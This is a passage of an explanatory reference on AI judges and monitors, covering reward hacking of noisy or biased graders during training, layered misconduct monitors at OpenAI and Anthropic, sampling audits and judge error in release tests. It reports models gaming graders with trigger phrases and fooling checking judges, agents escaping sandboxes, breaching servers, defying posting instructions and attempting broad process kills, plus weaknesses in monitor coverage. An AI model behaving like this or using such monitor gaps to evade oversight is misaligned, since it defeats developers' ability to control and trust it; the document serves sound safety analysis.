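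In other experiments in the survey, the effect of flipped rewards depended heavily on the model. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%, although the bracket is 0.4 at that rate and the formula predicts only slower learning.

One result appears to contradict the formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when researchers trained it on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when they used correct ones. The bracket in the formula is zero for a random reward, so the model should have learned nothing. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. It could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, whereas Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. Other researchers attribute the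 gain to a detail of the training algorithm, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

There is reason to be careful with claims that training tolerates noisy judges. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Some of the apparent tolerance may come from what those models already knew.

### Training with biased errors

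Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the effects of noise and bias in the same setting. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that software could always compute the right answer, and deliberately added errors to the grading. When the grading had no errors, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Both models also recovered from a grader that failed every correct answer written in English. They still learned to add, but they picked up habits a developer would not have wanted. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

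In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, false passes tied to a feature of the answer did lasting damage. A model trained with a clean grader reached 85.6% accuracy. When the grader passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code and invented the output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

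Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how often the trigger appears before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. Common triggers that accompany bad answers cause collapse. Triggers that accompany good answers spread even if they start out rare, and then progress stalls because nearly every answer passes. Rare triggers that accompany bad answers tend to die out before the model can exploit them.

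Training with a grader that makes fewer errors can produce a worse model. In one test, the grader passed any answer close enough to the correct one, whether too high or too low. The researchers then made it stricter by accepting near misses on one side only. The stricter grader passed fewer wrong answers, but the final results were worse, probably because the model gained by always guessing on the accepted side.

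Using a perfect grader on one training step in ten meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. For safety training, the closest equivalent would be careful human review, which is far too slow to use on half of all training steps.

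### Judges that models have learned to fool

Egashira and colleagues planted their triggers, but AI judges also have triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Zhao and colleagues, in which a model was trained on the scores of a judge that tended to pass answers opening with a stock reasoning phrase. After training, 94.26% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:" instead of an answer. In another of the surveyed papers, *AdvJudge-Zero*, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into producing empty answers that the judge accepted.

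These failures are so crude that a developer would spot them by reading a few outputs. A judge's bias toward confident wording or attractive formatting would be much harder to notice because the answers would still look good.

It matters whether a grader's errors are mostly wrong answers passed or right answers failed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) contrasts language-model judges, which tend to pass wrong answers, with rule-based checkers, which tend to fail right ones because of their format. Gupta and Joshi report that in the paper's tests on MATH-500, the judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones, so its bracket (one minus the two error rates) was about 0.50. The rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones, so its bracket was about 0.90. The paper proposes keeping the rule-based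 checker as the main grader and having a small judge review the answers it fails. The judge can then wrongly pass only answers that the checker has rejected, but this method requires a task with a checkable answer.

A judge's errors can also change during training, because the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a test outside training in which a judge without a reference answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A judge may therefore become much less accurate as training continues after a developer has checked it.

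Rubrics bring a separate problem, which a better judge can't fix. Mahmoud and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a medical model with a weak judge and looked at the criteria that it newly gave the model credit for. The share of this credit that was undeserved grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge there was no such trend. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric correctly, and the rubric had left out much of what made an answer good. (This too comes from Gupta and Joshi's survey, and the judges without a rubric may have had biases of their own.)

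### Choosing and combining judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters when the rubric stays the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with each of five judges, then tested the models on the English part of HealthBench, with GPT-4o mini as the grader. They also tried combining two judges. The table shows the scores.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
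|---|---:|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

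In medicine, training with the best single judge raised the score about twice as much as training with the worst. DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost the best judge for medicine, but training with it led to the lowest score of the five judges on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (0.345, compared with 0.406 for the best judge). A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that works well in one field will work well in another.

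GPT-4o mini ranked first among the single judges used for training, but it also graded the test, and a model trained on its scores could do well for that reason alone. When the researchers regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a judge from another model family, the rankings were similar and the best combination of judges still came first.

Averaging two judges' scores gave a result between those from using each judge alone. One reason may be that an average hides disagreement. An answer that one judge rates 5 and the other rates 1 gets the same reward as an answer that both rate 3, even though either the first answer has a serious fault or one of the judges has made a serious mistake.

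When the judges' ratings of an answer differed by more than about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the successful method replaced the answer's reward with the group average. The answer's advantage was then zero, so the model learned nothing from it. This affected about 5% of answers with the first pair of judges. The method also gave more weight to the more confident judge. A judge that put all its probability on a rating of 4 had a weight of 1, while one split evenly between 2 and 4 had a weight of 0.5.

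The evidence for this method is weaker than the final score of 0.364 makes it look. The score's 95% interval, 0.353 to 0.374, is above the interval for every single judge, but it accounts only for the choice of test questions and not for variation between training runs, which may be large. On a subset of 1,000 questions, dropping 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, while dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would hurt if dropping 5% helps. On GPQA Diamond, where the researchers trained each model five times, the method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

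Dropping answers that the judges disagree on also carries a particular risk for safety training. If only one of two judges notices that a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose, the method discards that warning. Liu, Harrington and colleagues point out this risk themselves. A developer could reduce it by having a person review the dropped answers.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

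Training on scores from several of these judges also made the model's answers much longer. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters after training, compared with about 4% before. The trained model scored 0.322 when the test left room for long answers, well above the untrained model, but only 0.208 when the test cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, below the untrained model's 0.266.

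The obvious remedy for long answers is to subtract a length penalty from the judge's score. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the test score rose slightly. But the test measured the quality of medical answers, so it couldn't detect other effects of the penalty.

To look for such side effects, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against a reward model with no length penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong one, four times each. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the strong penalty.

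| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence that the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

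Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers. This is plausible, but the result doesn't prove it. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and shorter answers may also have left the model less room to recall the facts. Either way, the penalty seriously reduced accuracy, which it wasn't meant to affect.

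The best-of-16 example shows that some substitution happens even between unrelated features. If the score is quality + 0.5 × style + 0.5 × confidence, selection raises quality by 1.44 and the other two by 0.72 each. Removing style from the score increases the gain in quality to 1.58, but it also increases the gain in confidence to 0.79, because selection now depends on fewer features. The correction is still worth making here, but it becomes harmful when the features are linked so that removing one pushes answers towards something worse.

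Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't reliably detect the problem, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test results. Only the starting policy model differs. After training, the correction succeeds without side effects in the first case and with a side effect in the second. In the third it moves the bias elsewhere, and in the fourth it lowers true quality without moving the bias. The fixed test can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't contain the answers that the trained model will write.

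After a published correction for length was applied to five reward models, four of them favoured shorter answers when one set of responses was compared prompt by prompt, as training does. Three of them did so more strongly than they had favoured longer or shorter answers before the correction. The average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but that figure didn't show the new preference because it pooled answers to different prompts.

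The remedy is to train a model briefly with the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to pick the best of several answers, and then measure what else has changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in addition to correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

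A reward model with no bias toward an unwanted trait can still strengthen it if better answers tend to have that trait. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy model whose better answers tended to mention "AI" and whose poorer answers didn't. Four independent reward models preferred answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. But as the number of answers to choose from grew, the winning answer contained the word more often, because the word was linked to higher quality. If a trait has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, picking the best of 16 answers on quality alone still raises the trait by about 0.88 standard deviations. Developers therefore have to check the answers for such links as well as checking the judge for bias. The researchers created this link deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises in ordinary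 training.

### Keeping monitors out of the reward

A developer could reduce a model's reward each time a misconduct monitor flags it. Suppose the model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 training tasks and the monitor catches 80. After training with the penalty, the monitor raises only 8 flags. The model may now misbehave in only 10 tasks, with the monitor still catching 80% of them. Or it may still misbehave in 100, but in ways the monitor catches only 8% of the time. The developer can't tell which happened from the number of flags alone.

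If the monitor does not affect the reward, training gives the model no direct reason to evade it, so a fall in flags is better evidence that misconduct has fallen. This is why OpenAI leaves the reward of a flagged training sample unchanged. For a similar reason, the company says it generally keeps graders from directly rewarding or penalising the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. That working is of little use for monitoring once the model has an incentive to make it look innocent.

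If an agent cheats on a task and gets full marks, leaving the reward unchanged means that training reinforces the cheating. The developer has to find the flaw that let cheating earn full marks and correct the task or its grader. OpenAI also uses flags to decide whether to continue a training run. Runs whose misconduct goes unnoticed are more likely to continue, so these decisions somewhat favor misconduct that the monitor misses. This effect is far weaker than a reward's, because the developer makes only a handful of such decisions, while the training algorithm compares answers at every step.

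A separate monitor is also of little use if the same tricks fool it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained on the scores of reasoning judges learned to write answers that also deceived the stronger judge meant to check them. These answers won 89.6% of the stronger judge's comparisons on a creative-writing test. In another experiment, researchers planted biases in a rubric judge and gave the finished runs to an auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge. The agent flagged all six runs in which the model had exploited a bias. It had an advantage because it looked for any suspicious pattern instead of applying the rubric that the model had learned to satisfy. But six runs is a small sample, and planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones.

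## How do judges perform as monitors of live systems?

Even a good judge can produce mostly false alerts, as the first table of this reference showed with a base rate of 2%. The share of false alerts is much higher when misbehaviour is rarer. Suppose AI agents take 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, and a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% reviews every action. It flags 90 of the harmful actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable ones. Its precision is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%, so a responder would open about 112 alerts for each harmful action found. At five minutes per alert, reading all the alerts would take about 840 hours.

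### Adding more judges

The usual remedy is to have a second judge review only what the first one flags. If the second judge has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 81 of the 90 true alerts and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. Precision rises to 45%, but the system misses nine more actions.

Two judges are unlikely to make independent errors when they read the same transcript with the same rubric, because an action that looks suspicious to one will often look suspicious to the other. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks.

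| Arrangement | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One judge | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second judge, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Second judge repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Second judge repeats half of the false alarms | 81 | 5,000 | 1.6% |

In the last row, the second judge only halves the responders' work. Misses that both judges share matter less here than in a voting panel, because the second judge never sees a harmful action that the first one passes. A developer therefore mainly needs a second judge that doesn't flag the same innocent actions as the first. Giving it different evidence, such as network logs, may help more than switching to another model that reads the same transcript.

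Later judges can't recover a case that an earlier judge dropped, so developers tend to start with a judge that uses little compute and flags readily, then use judges that need more compute to remove false alarms. Here is an invented chain for the same million actions.

| Layer | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Items reviewed | Harmful items flagged | Acceptable items flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
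| Cheap screen | 99% | 10% | 1,000,000 | 99 | 99,990 |
| Model-based reviewer | 95% | 0.5% | 100,089 | 94 | 500 |
| Investigator | 95% | 5% | 594 | 89 | 25 |

People would receive 114 alerts, 78% of them real, and the expensive investigator would handle fewer than 600 cases. But each rate after the first applies only to cases that the previous layer flagged, which are harder than average. A developer who measured the reviewer on ordinary traffic and used that figure in the table would probably expect far too few false alarms.

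### OpenAI's layered monitor

OpenAI's monitor for its own agents is a chain of this kind. In March, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described an earlier version that used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review coding sessions after they ended and sent suspicious cases to people.

In July, agents running an internal OpenAI research model escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't switched on for that evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), so judge errors played no part in the incident.

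OpenAI then expanded the system and described it in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). The expanded system has four layers, numbered 0 to 3.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally. They aren't AI judges in the sense used here, because they don't read text or apply a written rubric. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the extra false alarms. Traffic from reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models, and from internal use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, skips the probes and goes straight to Layer 1.

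Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

If the reviewer flags something, a Layer 2 agent investigates. It can read the monitored agent's full history, check what an evaluation was for, and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses separate security investigators, which look for incidents that need a response, and alignment investigators, which look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

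On sensitive workloads, Layer 3 checks the transcript against network logs, other system records and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person. Its mistakes are the most likely to differ from those of the other layers. A reviewer and an investigator could both misread an agent's account of what it did, but a network log can show whether a connection took place.

### Who receives the alerts

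Responders who receive an alert can inspect the affected systems and contain the incident, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. But false alarms limit how widely OpenAI can use urgent alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from other workloads reach staff during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off urgent alerts for internal Codex traffic. The company says it is building a safeguard that would pause an activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

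These limits are a practical effect of the base-rate problem. Even a highly sensitive judge does little to stop a fast-moving incident if the developer has had to turn off pager alerts because of its false alarms.

OpenAI also runs a version of the monitor on some outside customers' use of tools with its most capable models. That version doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the software supports it, the judge's verdict can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. The monitor covers tool use through OpenAI's Responses API but not through its Chat Completions API. Some customers have agreements that OpenAI will not retain their data, which can limit how much context the judge sees.

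### Coverage

A monitor can only catch misconduct in traffic it reviews. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% but reviews only 75% of the traffic, it catches about 68% of all misconduct, assuming misconduct is equally common in the rest.

OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in autumn 2026. It says it also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI said it monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

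The only outside check covered the monitor as it was before the expansion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it for three weeks from 21 July. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for review, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

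The old monitor may also have failed to review about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover between May and July, because it didn't check the steps in which an agent summarises its work. An agent writes such a summary when its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is nearly full, and then continues from the summary. The new version reviews Codex sessions at every summary as well as at the end of every turn.

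METR and Redwood also found ways an agent could in principle have avoided or disabled monitoring, most of which OpenAI says it has since fixed. The exercise was a pilot, OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary, and the testers didn't evaluate OpenAI's later changes.

### The replay and the September incident

In the best-known test of the new system, OpenAI replayed the behaviour recorded in the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the real incident.

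The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and nobody has published an independent check of it. It covers a single incident, which the company knew about when it strengthened the system. It shows that the monitor can recognise this incident, but not how often it would catch others or how many false alarms it would raise.

Responders also could not count on having all 30 hours. The July agents were running in an evaluation, and under the rules Diario TI describes, alerts from evaluations reach staff only during working hours. If agents escaped on a Friday evening, 30 hours could pass before anyone was due to see the alert, unless the system had paused the work automatically.

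A live case from September is better evidence because nobody knew the answer in advance. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. NDTV Profit reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. The timings again come from OpenAI itself. The case is also a success, and estimating the monitor's sensitivity would require knowing how many other incidents it missed.

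OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and audits current internal traffic. It reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna. Some of that advantage comes from OpenAI having optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. According to Diario TI, the company's account gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders can't fill in the table for the invented chain with OpenAI's real numbers.

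### Random checks of unflagged traffic

Reviewing only a monitor's alerts can't reveal what it misses. OpenAI is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends a random 5% of the activity the probes don't flag to the Layer 1 reviewer.

Suppose the probes leave 1,000,000 items unflagged, and the reviewer examines 50,000 of them and finds nothing. If a share *r* of the unflagged items is harmful, the chance that the sample contains none is

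(1 − *r*)^50,000.

This falls to 5% when *r* is about 6 in 100,000, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below that. Dividing 3 by the number of items reviewed gives approximately the same limit.

A rate of six in 100,000 allows for 60 harmful items in the million, which is a lot when harmful actions make up only 10 in 100,000, as in the opening example. If a monitor caught 90 harmful items and missed 60, its sensitivity would be 60%, and an audit that found no misses would barely rule this out. If the monitor missed ten, as in the example, a 5% sample would contain none of them about 60% of the time.

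The estimate is also imprecise when the reviewer finds only a few harmful items. If the reviewer found three among the 50,000, the best estimate would be 60 in the full million, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 175.

The limit of 6 in 100,000 applies only to misconduct that the reviewer can recognise. If the reviewer catches half of the harmful items, the limit doubles to 12 in 100,000. If it never recognises a certain kind of misconduct, a clean result gives no information about that kind, however large the sample. A person could read 500 of the same items as a check on the reviewer. If they found nothing, the limit would be 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000, which is 100 times higher but wouldn't depend on an AI judge being right.

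Random checks are much more likely to catch repeated misconduct than a single act. If each item has a 5% chance of selection, an agent that misbehaves once has a 95% chance of escaping the sample, while one that misbehaves in 59 items has only a 5% chance. A developer worried about brief but serious actions, such as deleting a database, is more likely to catch them by reviewing every use of the relevant tool than by sampling all activity at random.

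A reviewer with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 500 of the 50,000 items, and a person or an automated system would have to investigate them before the developer could conclude that the audit found no real problems.

### Published error rates for Claude Code

Anthropic has published error rates for an AI judge used in its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code normally asks the user's permission before taking certain actions, but in auto mode the judge decides instead. The judge's first stage gives a quick verdict, and its second stage reasons about the action only if the first stage flags it.

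In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, while both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage therefore kept about one in 21 of the first stage's false alarms. This is far better than in the opening example, where the second judge was almost useless because it kept one in two.

It also dropped some true alerts. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the first stage missed 1.8% and the full system missed 5.7%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full system missed 17%. Because this sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%.

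A false-positive rate of 0.4% can still interrupt a long session. If the judge checks 100 acceptable actions and its errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that it blocks at least one of them. With 500 actions, the chance is 87%. But a false alarm does little harm, because the agent receives the refusal and can try a safer method. The system stops and involves a person only after repeated refusals. Anthropic can therefore accept a false-positive rate that would be unworkable if a person had to respond to every block.

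These are also the developer's own figures, but a user can use them to estimate how many errors to expect. If 1 in 1,000 checked actions oversteps the user's wishes, a million actions contain 1,000 such cases. The judge would block about 830 of them, along with about 4,000 acceptable actions, so its precision would be 17%. The other 170 or so would get through, which is a good reason not to treat auto mode as a replacement for careful review when a mistake would be costly.

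### Judges that look for product failures

Some live judges look for patterns across many conversations instead of incidents that need an immediate response. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes judges that read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. They look for signs that a user's mood got worse, then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused it. Software groups the findings by theme.

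In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data but didn't specify whether it should clear certain cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all of their data. A judge that saw only the request and the code might have accepted the answer, since the mistake became apparent only when the user reacted. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and kept the user waiting for hours, although it couldn't do the work.

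Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Checking these conversations is therefore a good way to find violations, but most violations may still be elsewhere. If mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they make up only about 18% of all conversations with violations. Checking only these conversations would miss, for instance, wrong answers that pleased the user.

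A judge can also flag a real problem for the wrong reason. One user asked ChatGPT to polish messages asking another person for money, in what looked like a possible romance scam. The monitoring system flagged the conversation because it misclassified the pleas in the messages as the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The system might have missed a similar request written in a cheerful tone.

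Sheahan tested the judges on real conversations and on deliberately difficult ones written by people. GPT-5 did better than the older model o3, which did better than o1, both at estimating how serious a problem was and on F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The test contained more bad behaviour than real traffic does, which is sensible for comparing judges but raises F1. The judge in the first table of this reference, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, has an F1 of 0.86 when 20% of cases are bad and 0.41 when 2% are. A developer therefore can't use an F1 score from a test like this to predict how many flags on live traffic will be false.

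The grouped findings matched known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o and making fewer untrue statements. This is a reasonable check, though a judge that finds familiar problems won't necessarily find new ones. False alarms do less harm here because a researcher can read examples from a theme before acting on it, and nobody has to respond within minutes.

### Long tasks

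A judge that reviews actions one at a time can miss misconduct that spans many of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described problems with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub.

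A judge that saw only the last action would see a coding agent submitting code to a project that had requested it. To recognise the problem, it would also need to see the original instruction and what the agent did during that hour.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the model's full sequence of actions so far. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases.

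That last judgement seems generous given the examples. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on the machine. No harm resulted, but only because the command timed out. If the developer grades severity by what happened instead of by what the model tried to do, an attempt that fails by luck can make the monitor's record look better.

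The model also didn't always repeat the same actions, because its output is partly random and OpenAI couldn't recreate each environment perfectly. With so few cases, these differences could affect how many were caught. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, although the monitor and users could have missed some.

Reviewing whole trajectories takes a lot of compute. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. A judge that reads each step once, in isolation, processes 200,000 tokens. If it rereads the entire transcript after every step, it processes about 20 million. Rereading after every 20 steps reduces this to 1.1 million, but an agent could then take up to 20 steps before anyone noticed a problem.

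OpenAI made the same compromise in its October system. For frontier training and internal Codex use, the reviewer runs when a turn ends and when the agent summarises its earlier work. A turn can last hours, so the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

### When error rates go out of date

A judge's measured error rates can become inaccurate even if the judge doesn't change. In the earlier password example, the judge's false-positive rate was 40% for password work but only 5% overall, because about 10% of the acceptable transcripts involved passwords. If a new product feature raises that share to 30%, the overall rate rises to almost 13%. The number of alerts more than doubles, and a developer could easily mistake this for worse behavior by the agents.

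The agents being monitored also change. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. If a developer replaces the first model with the second, the judge's sensitivity can fall even if its prompt and rubric stay the same. OpenAI tests for changes in monitorability during training and before deployment, and it does not use its monitors in the training reward.

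Developers also update the judge. A new judge model may be better overall but apply the rubric more strictly. In the opening example, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would add about 10,000 false alarms per million actions. A prompt written for one model may also not suit the next, as OpenAI's comparison of Sol, Terra and Luna illustrates. A monitor's error rates also change when developers adjust it to interrupt people less often, as OpenAI has done with its trajectory monitor.

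Anyone who uses flags to follow a trend, as OpenAI does during training, will find a sudden rise hard to interpret if the judge changed in the same week. The simplest solution is to run the old and new judges on the same traffic for a while and have people read the cases where the judges disagree.

People's standards can change as well. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied how people develop criteria for AI judges and found "criteria drift": people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs also helps them work out their criteria. For example, a reviewer might at first accept "the tests pass" from an agent that ran only the quick tests, then start to call such statements misleading after seeing several users rely on them. The early and late labels then follow different rules, so a judge that agreed with the early labels appears to have become worse.

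A developer can deal with this by recording which version of the rubric each label used, then relabelling some old cases whenever the rubric changes. Freezing the first version would make the numbers easier to compare but preserve a standard the reviewers no longer believe in.

Revalidation means measuring the judge's error rates again after any of these changes. Finding enough truly bad cases is the hard part. If a judge catches 45 of 50 known incidents, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. To reliably detect a fall from 90% to 80%, a developer would need about 200 incidents to test the judge before the change and another 200 to test it afterward. Running both versions of the judge on the same incidents can reduce that number.

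Testing false-positive rates also takes large samples, because the rate a monitor needs can be very low. For half of the alerts in the opening example to be real, the judge's false-positive rate would have to be about 9 in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 33,000 acceptable actions with no false alarms.

Recorded incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only misconduct that someone noticed. A monitor can do very well on them and still miss whatever earlier monitors missed. Simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts help fill this gap, but their writers can include only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that existing tests hadn't covered, and the company discovered this only when its staff began using the model.

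## How do judge errors distort a safety test and the release decision that rests on it?

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it and what the next round of safety training should cover. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that people designed.

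### From transcripts to a release decision

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a coding agent ignores a ban on touching certain files. The developer runs the agent in a test harness, which Anthropic describes as software that gives the agent tasks, records its steps, grades the results and adds them up. If a language model does the grading, it labels each transcript a pass or a fail. The harness divides the fails by the total number of transcripts, and the developer compares this failure rate with its release threshold. Reviewers then weigh the result with other evidence and recommend for or against release.

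The judge's errors enter when it labels the transcripts, and the division carries them into the rate. If *r* is the true failure rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate, then

observed rate = *r·s* + (1 − *r*)·*f*.

The first term is the real failures that the judge catches, and the second is the acceptable transcripts that it wrongly fails. Misses lower the observed rate and false alarms raise it, so the two can cancel out. If a model's true failure rate is 5%, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 1% would also report 5%, but a fifth of the transcripts it marked as failures would be acceptable.

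Judge errors can also make the more dangerous of two models look safer. In this invented example, the limit is 4% and the judge catches 80% of each model's real failures. Model A truly fails 2% of the time, but it discusses risky options at length before rejecting them, so the judge wrongly flags 3% of its acceptable transcripts. Model B truly fails 4.5% of the time, but its reports are brief and bland, so the judge wrongly flags only 0.2% of its acceptable transcripts. The table shows the result for 1,000 transcripts from each model.

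| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real failures | 20 | 45 |
| Real failures that the judge catches | 16 | 36 |
| Acceptable transcripts that the judge fails | 29 | 2 |
| Observed failure rate | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Decision with a 4% limit | Hold | Release |

The developer holds back model A and releases model B, which fails more than twice as often. False alarms cause this reversal by adding 2.9 percentage points to A's measured failure rate and only 0.2 to B's. Even without false alarms, B would pass with a measured rate of 3.6%, because the judge misses some of its failures. If a judge catches only 80% of failures, a model with a true failure rate of 5% can still meet a 4% limit.

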